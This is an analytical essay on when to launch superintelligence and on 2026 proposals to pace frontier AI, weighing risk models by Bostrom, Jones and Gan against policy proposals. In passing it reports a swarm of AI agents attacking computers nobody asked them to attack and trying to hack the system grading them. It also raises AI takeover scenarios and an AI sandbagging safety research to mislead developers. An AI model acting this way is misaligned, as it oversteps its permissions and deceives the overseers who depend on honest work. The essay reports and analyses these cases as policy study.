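Safety research is unlikely to advance at a constant rate, because researchers cannot test a system that does not exist yet. Bostrom therefore separates the time before AGI is available from any pause between then and full deployment. He assumes rapid progress at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, then by 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that, so the first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk.

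Suppose AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50 percent, and safety research removes 5 percent of it each year until then. The best pause once AGI arrives is 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 20 percent at launch. If people could also choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan for those now alive would be to get it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The plan adds about six percentage points of risk but brings superintelligence five years sooner.

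He also recommends basing the launch date on test results. In one version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and the system takes a series of tests that a dangerous system tends to fail. With AGI five years away and safety progress at 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results justify ending the wait.

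The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of progress, which Bostrom considers plausible but has not measured. The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a dangerous system might escape or be stolen while researchers are still testing it.

A pause also requires that developers be able to stop. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore require rivals to cooperate. If they refused, a developer that had rushed to AGI would have brought the danger forward without gaining the time to reduce it.

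### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when it would help. Badly written rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork without reducing the risk. Development might move to less careful countries, or into military projects if governments exempted national security. Countries that agreed to stop might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating.

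If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended, and people would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. The world would also be exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced. A government that built a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause might keep using it afterward. The pause could also become permanent, particularly if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

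Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to push work into the military. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would avoid that problem, but if it lasted too long, nobody could resume work outside it. Supporters of the 2026 pacing proposals face similar tradeoffs.

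The list contains no probabilities, so it cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the failures also exclude each other. For instance, a ban that rivals easily evade is unlikely to prevent superintelligence forever. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could still do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

### Killing 97 percent

One reader of the paper pointed out a footnote saying that *p* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In that case, killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each is better under the simple model, because it averages 42 years per person, slightly more than 40. The reader thought almost everyone would find this horrifying. Yet the original gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares about humanity's survival, since it could leave no survivors to rebuild.

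Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, although the title of his table of risk limits uses the word "acceptable". Given its assumptions, the model shows only that launching at a risk below that level would raise average life expectancy. He had built the later models partly because the first one leaves out so much. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and noted that the lottery would leave some people with far more life than others.

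The reader answered that the same problem arises in the later models, with smaller numbers. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research removes 5 percent of it a year, existing people do best if the system is launched when the risk is still 32 percent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also weaker than it looks, because launching a system with a known 32 percent chance of killing everyone is a deliberate act.

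### Consent and other people's wishes

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population, though not from everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent.

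Häggström also complains that some versions of the model favor launching immediately at a risk of 95 percent. In the version that counts only years of life, this is true only if safety research makes no progress. If research removed 10 percent of the risk each year, the best delay would be 15.5 years. His point about consent does not depend on these numbers. Nobody can refuse the launch of a superintelligence on her own behalf, the way a patient can refuse an operation that would probably extend her life.

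Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adding that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He agreed that concern for children favors waiting, but said that people also want their parents to live, which favors hurrying, and that he expects the two to roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for families, but the argument doesn't extend to humanity's survival, which Bostrom conceded would need a separate analysis that he had set aside and might never write.

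Another commenter argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people were sure to be happy until they died. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. A third participant cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked without further explanation, but many more did when told to imagine that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.

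Other readers asked why the paper treats superintelligence as the main hope for longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer delay worthwhile, though he thinks it has been slow so far.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom told his critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth about ethics, but that he wanted to work out its implications because it may be part of a better theory. Even a small concession to future people makes the optimal delay much longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the optimal delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000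 years.

Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would wait longer still. Binder's 2021 post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the state risk of waiting. The comparison ignores ordinary deaths unless they make extinction more likely. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that selfish people would accept a higher one.

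The following example uses an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year throughout:

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Risk at the best launch date | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of people die | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Existing people, with a lower death rate | 1% of people die | 8% | about 17 years |
| Humanity's long-term survival | 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | about 38 years |

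The last delay would be about 60 years if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes were 0.01 percent. It would be more than a century if safety research removed only 2 percent of the risk a year, the pace Bostrom assumes for the final stage of a long pause. In this example, people should wait under every view, but the length of the wait differs by decades between views.

### Wealth, longer lives and the cost of safety

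Jones reaches much lower limits on risk when the benefit of AI is mainly money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the gains. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δv,

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With these numbers, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. Jones starts *v* at 6, and it rises as people get richer.

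How fast *v* rises depends on γ, the exponent that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, *v* reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. If γ is 2, *v* reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer, which takes about four and a half years and carries a total risk of about 4 percent.

People would accept far more risk from AI if it lengthened their lives. Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates, even people with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept a risk of roughly 25 to 30 percent, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, keep their value as people get richer. This helps explain why Bostrom's limits are so high, and why they depend so much on whether superintelligence would defeat aging.

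In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a death risk of roughly 0.3 percent from COVID-19. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

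That is an upper limit, because spending might not reduce the risk by much. Even after allowing for this and giving no weight to future generations, Jones finds that spending more than 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion.

If such spending made safety research much faster, existing people would have a shorter wait and face a lower risk at launch. In Bostrom's basic model with an initial risk of 50 percent, raising safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 to 3.9 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19 to about 3 percent. Nobody knows whether money could speed up safety research that much, so Jones has to assume a range of values for how well the spending works.

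## Whether slowing AI buys time for defenses

Extra time might make AI safer even if extra money cannot speed up safety research. In 2026, several groups proposed slowing the development of the most capable AI models to gain that time. They disagree about what people would achieve during the delay, and therefore about how long it should last.

People could use the time gained by slowing AI to learn how to control AI systems, build defenses such as software fixes and vaccines, or negotiate laws and treaties. Time helps most where progress depends on people. For example, a year without stronger models would let software maintainers work through some of the flaws that Project Glasswing has reported. But slowing AI would also delay any defense that needs a stronger model.

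### The proposals of July and August 2026

The AI Futures Project proposes the longest delay. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and in July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both. Under this policy, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation and not a prediction.

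In the Plan A scenario, companies publish all their AI research, so governments can see what they are building and dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a standoff in which they could destroy each other's AI hardware. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the agreement with China the linchpin, because American officials in the story fear that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the underlying view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Even with the slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

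Later in July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 of them signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. They asked only for the ability to slow down and did not say what a slowdown should look like.

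In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options that the United States could adopt without waiting for China. They work mostly by controlling how companies use their computing power, or compute:

| Rule | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All compute serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
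| Set minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak |
| Limit which models can help with AI research | Only models trained at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap the risk each company creates | Less than 1% existential risk a month | The cap is only as good as the assessors' judgment |

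The AI Futures Project would use the pause as a stopgap, then adopt either the minimum shares or the limit on research models. It thinks the risk cap would be best if assessors could apply it competently, because companies would then have a reason to choose safer designs as well as to slow down.

The requirement to publish safety research addresses a problem like the one von Neumann described. Regulators would struggle to tell research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, and much research does both. But if a company has to publish whatever it does with a quarter of its compute, it gains little advantage by using that quarter for capabilities research, since its competitors can read the results. However, a company might keep its best models out of the published experiments to protect its secrets, which would make the safety research less useful.

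To illustrate the risk cap, the AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from people. It guesses that the cap could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. So even the cap's supporters do not expect a slowdown by the United States alone to make AI safe. They point out that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a catastrophic failure, which would be far less serious than losing control of AI.

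### Amodei's two essays

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

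Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers had no good use for the time. Models at the time could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, and he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology in bacteria. But he considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

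He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The United States would also seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step would not slow AI development by itself, but it would let others check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

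In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and, more generally, control the pace of frontier AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

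The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a reply for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) calls this a good first step. He estimates that if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He expects shorter delays from Anthropic's voluntary measures. Its experimental 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, he estimates. He expects a six-week delay to one training run to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

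These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty. But if they are even roughly right, the measures Amodei has specified so far would provide much less than the year or two he says people could use well. Under his proposal, a government agency could lengthen the waiting period, but it would probably have to do so several times to provide that much time.

### Slowing one kind of research to speed up another

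The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that generally favors faster innovation, found the word "pacing" in the employees' letter too vague to judge. It proposed a version that combines slowing with selective acceleration. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to other work.

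Some of these resources would go to making AI models safer or strengthening society against their misuse. The rest would help spread AI's benefits, by serving more customers or building specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. IFP argues that innovation as a whole need not slow, and that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

Most of IFP's 23 recommendations concern preparation. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI, and spending on cybersecurity, pandemic defenses, and technology to verify how computers are used. Much of this would be worthwhile even if AI never automates its own research. IFP also warns that if nobody prepares, a frightened public may demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers, which would block useful applications of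 AI as well as dangerous research.

The proposal avoids one weakness of a broad slowdown, because defenders could keep using the best existing models while companies held back on the next ones. It also directs resources to defenses rather than relying on someone to use the delay to build them. But IFP does not settle the hardest questions, including which activities to restrict, how strong the incentives should be, and how much time officials have to decide. Reassigning people also takes longer than reassigning compute. An engineer who has spent years making models more capable may not be much help to a hospital trying to replace insecure equipment.

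### Benefits, China and commercial motives

Opponents of pacing can quote Amodei on the harm a delay might do. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If advanced AI would eventually prevent even 5 percent of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean about three million more deaths.

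The size of this loss depends on whether the cures need stronger models or better use of existing ones. Several of the proposals would give customers, including medical researchers, a larger share of compute. That would do little to offset the loss if the great advances come only from far more capable AI. Under Plan A, people would have to wait until 2040 for superintelligence.

The most politically powerful objection is that China would overtake the United States. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump rejected pacing in September because it would give China an advantage, and called the idea a "sick conspiracy" two days after Amodei's first essay appeared. If China did not also slow down, a long American pause would only change who built dangerous AI. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord on superintelligence had since advocated steps similar to embedded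 evaluators, and that the United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither step limits how fast AI advances.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so they would slow down somewhat too. American companies also have weak security, so China might quickly steal a powerful model produced in a race. These points suggest that the United States could pause for several months without losing its lead, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

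Others distrust the people who want to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for customers and investors encourages companies to take risks. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company could profit from rules that make it harder for rivals to overtake it. The simplest of the AI Futures Project's options might also please investors for a while, because companies would stop using compute for research and sell all of it to customers.

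Pacing could also hurt the leader, since a pause gives slower rivals time to catch up. Karpf's objection therefore applies mainly to rules that the companies write or enforce themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favorably to Amodei's first essay, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, but agreement among competitors does not replace an outside check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter measures, thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate and that, by trying to set an example from the front, the company encourages everyone else to race.

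### Dividing compute between progress and safety

It is unclear whether extra time would make AI much safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote a model in November 2026 to see what the answer depends on. It covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

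A laboratory in the model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The term h(F) is state risk, the risk from operating a model of that capability, and k(F)Ḟ is step risk, the risk from moving to a more capable one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. It lowers both kinds of risk by the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

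In the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of the hazard from every later model. Giving safety research all the compute, or 20 times as much, makes knowledge grow only about 2.7 times as fast, so building that knowledge takes time however much compute a laboratory uses. Most of it has to exist before the last three months, because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes then.

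Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month and to delay progress by no more than a year, the time China would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30, including the year's delay. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

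One policy that can work is to learn first and develop later. For example, a laboratory could spend a year only on safety research while its compute quadruples, then follow its original development path a year late. The same capability research would then take 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50, leaving the rest for safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity. Customers receive nothing for 30 months but lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of service, because the later services are worth much more. A company would need other funding to cover its expenses during those 30 months. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a version with only 7.5 months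 of pure safety research would be enough. Customers would then lose about 4 percent of five-year value, but the risk would be 8 percent instead of 2.

The policy also relies on lessons from early models still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models advance, and later models make safety research three times as productive, a year-long pause that starts about nine months into the period leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for one that starts immediately. Amodei's remark about experimenting on bacteria reflects the same concern about learning from models that are too simple.

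### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan also tests what happens if safety research produces no knowledge at all. One might expect any slowdown to do harm in that case, since it adds waiting without adding protection. But the result depends on how the laboratory slows down:

| Rule, if safety research achieves nothing | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Hold capability research to 7.7% of compute | up 5.4 points |
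| Allow only models from 21 months earlier to help with research | up 16.8 points |
| Pause for 12 months at the start | down 4.7 points |

Limiting research compute makes the laboratory spend longer at every level of capability, including the last and most dangerous ones. The period lasts 30 months instead of 18, which adds state risk (the risk that builds up over time) without removing any step risk (the risk from the transition itself). Restricting research to old models does more harm because it slows progress most near the end.

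A pause at the start comes when the model is weakest and least dangerous. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory has four times as much when research resumes. It then moves through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, and finishes only about five months late. The wait adds 0.03 to cumulative hazard, and the faster finish removes 0.20. If the pause begins after about month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster finish removes, because the model in operation is already dangerous.

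Many people would regard that faster finish as a danger. A compute overhang is the extra computing power that builds up while a slowdown keeps companies from using it for research. The AI Futures Project compares this overhang to dry tinder because it could set off a very rapid advance once an international agreement ended. Its Plan A therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction.

The early pause lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's calculation only because he assumes that moving through a step twice as fast makes it no more dangerous overall. If the monthly risk from a step rose with the square of the pace, a possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for, the same pause would raise the risk by nearly 3 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the benefit of a pause in which people learn nothing is too uncertain to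 rely on.

### Where the numbers come from

The scenario's figures of 18 months and a 75 percent risk come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as an example, and Gan says they are not estimates. Others expect much less danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes.

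The productivity of safety research is even less certain. Gan chose the figure of 8.3 percent a month because it makes a 12-month pause lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which matches the AI Futures Project's guess about what its risk cap could achieve. The model assumes how well safety research works, so it cannot provide evidence that such research works. Gan also assumes that laboratories obey the rules and that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top human experts.

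What the model does show is how much depends on that one unknown. If a laboratory pauses at the start for *t* months, keeps safety research at its usual level and then continues as before, with no benefit from growing compute, Gan's formula for cumulative hazard is

H = 0.00235 (1 − e^(−mt))/m + 1.386 e^(−mt).

Here *m* is the monthly growth of safety knowledge, about 0.086 at the productivity Gan assumes. The first part is the danger of waiting, and the second is the danger that remains afterward. The risk of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which gives the following results:

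| Length of pause | Gan's assumed productivity | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 58% |
| 5 years | 3% | 14% | 37% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% | 19% |

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, two years would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei hopes. If it is a quarter as productive, two years would leave the risk above 50 percent, and people would need something like the decade in Plan A. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, two years at Gan's assumed productivity would lower it to about 4 percent.

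### What is known about the productivity of safety research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether a model cheats or lies less often after a change in its training, but they cannot observe how often superintelligent systems would take over and could not safely run an experiment to find out.

The most encouraging evidence is that AI can already do some safety research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. If such results are typical, a year of research in 2027 could accomplish far more than one in 2023, which would support Amodei's view that the time has become valuable.

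But the researchers could score the results of that project, and a good score on one problem doesn't establish that risk has fallen. IFP says AI's gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. Whether a system much smarter than its testers would stay honest once it had real power may be one of those messier problems. An AI system that wanted to mislead its developers might also deliberately do poor safety research, and the developers would have trouble noticing if they relied on it to check its own work.

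The value of a delay depends partly on whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next, which researchers can test. If they do, early research is worth more, and a short delay is more likely to be enough. If every generation needs new methods, much of what people learn during a pause could be out of date by the time the dangerous models arrive. Better evidence about how productive the research is would also make safety cheaper, because without it regulators have to plan for the worst plausible case.

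Lifland and Amodei expect different results from this research, but they also have different standards. Amodei wrote in September that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, and in November that the right choices could make it very small. Lifland wants developers to know "with high confidence" how to make superintelligent AI safe before anyone builds it. He does not think that knowledge is only a year or two away, even if AI speeds up the research, and he calls the companies' plans for using AI this way nebulous. Cutting the risk from 75 to 18 percent might count as a great reduction, but it would not meet Lifland's standard.

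This disagreement about research also determines how much Chinese cooperation each side needs. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matches plans to the time available for safety work: about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a single company uses up its own lead. If one year is enough, the United States might manage almost alone. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would try to slow it down by other means and have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.
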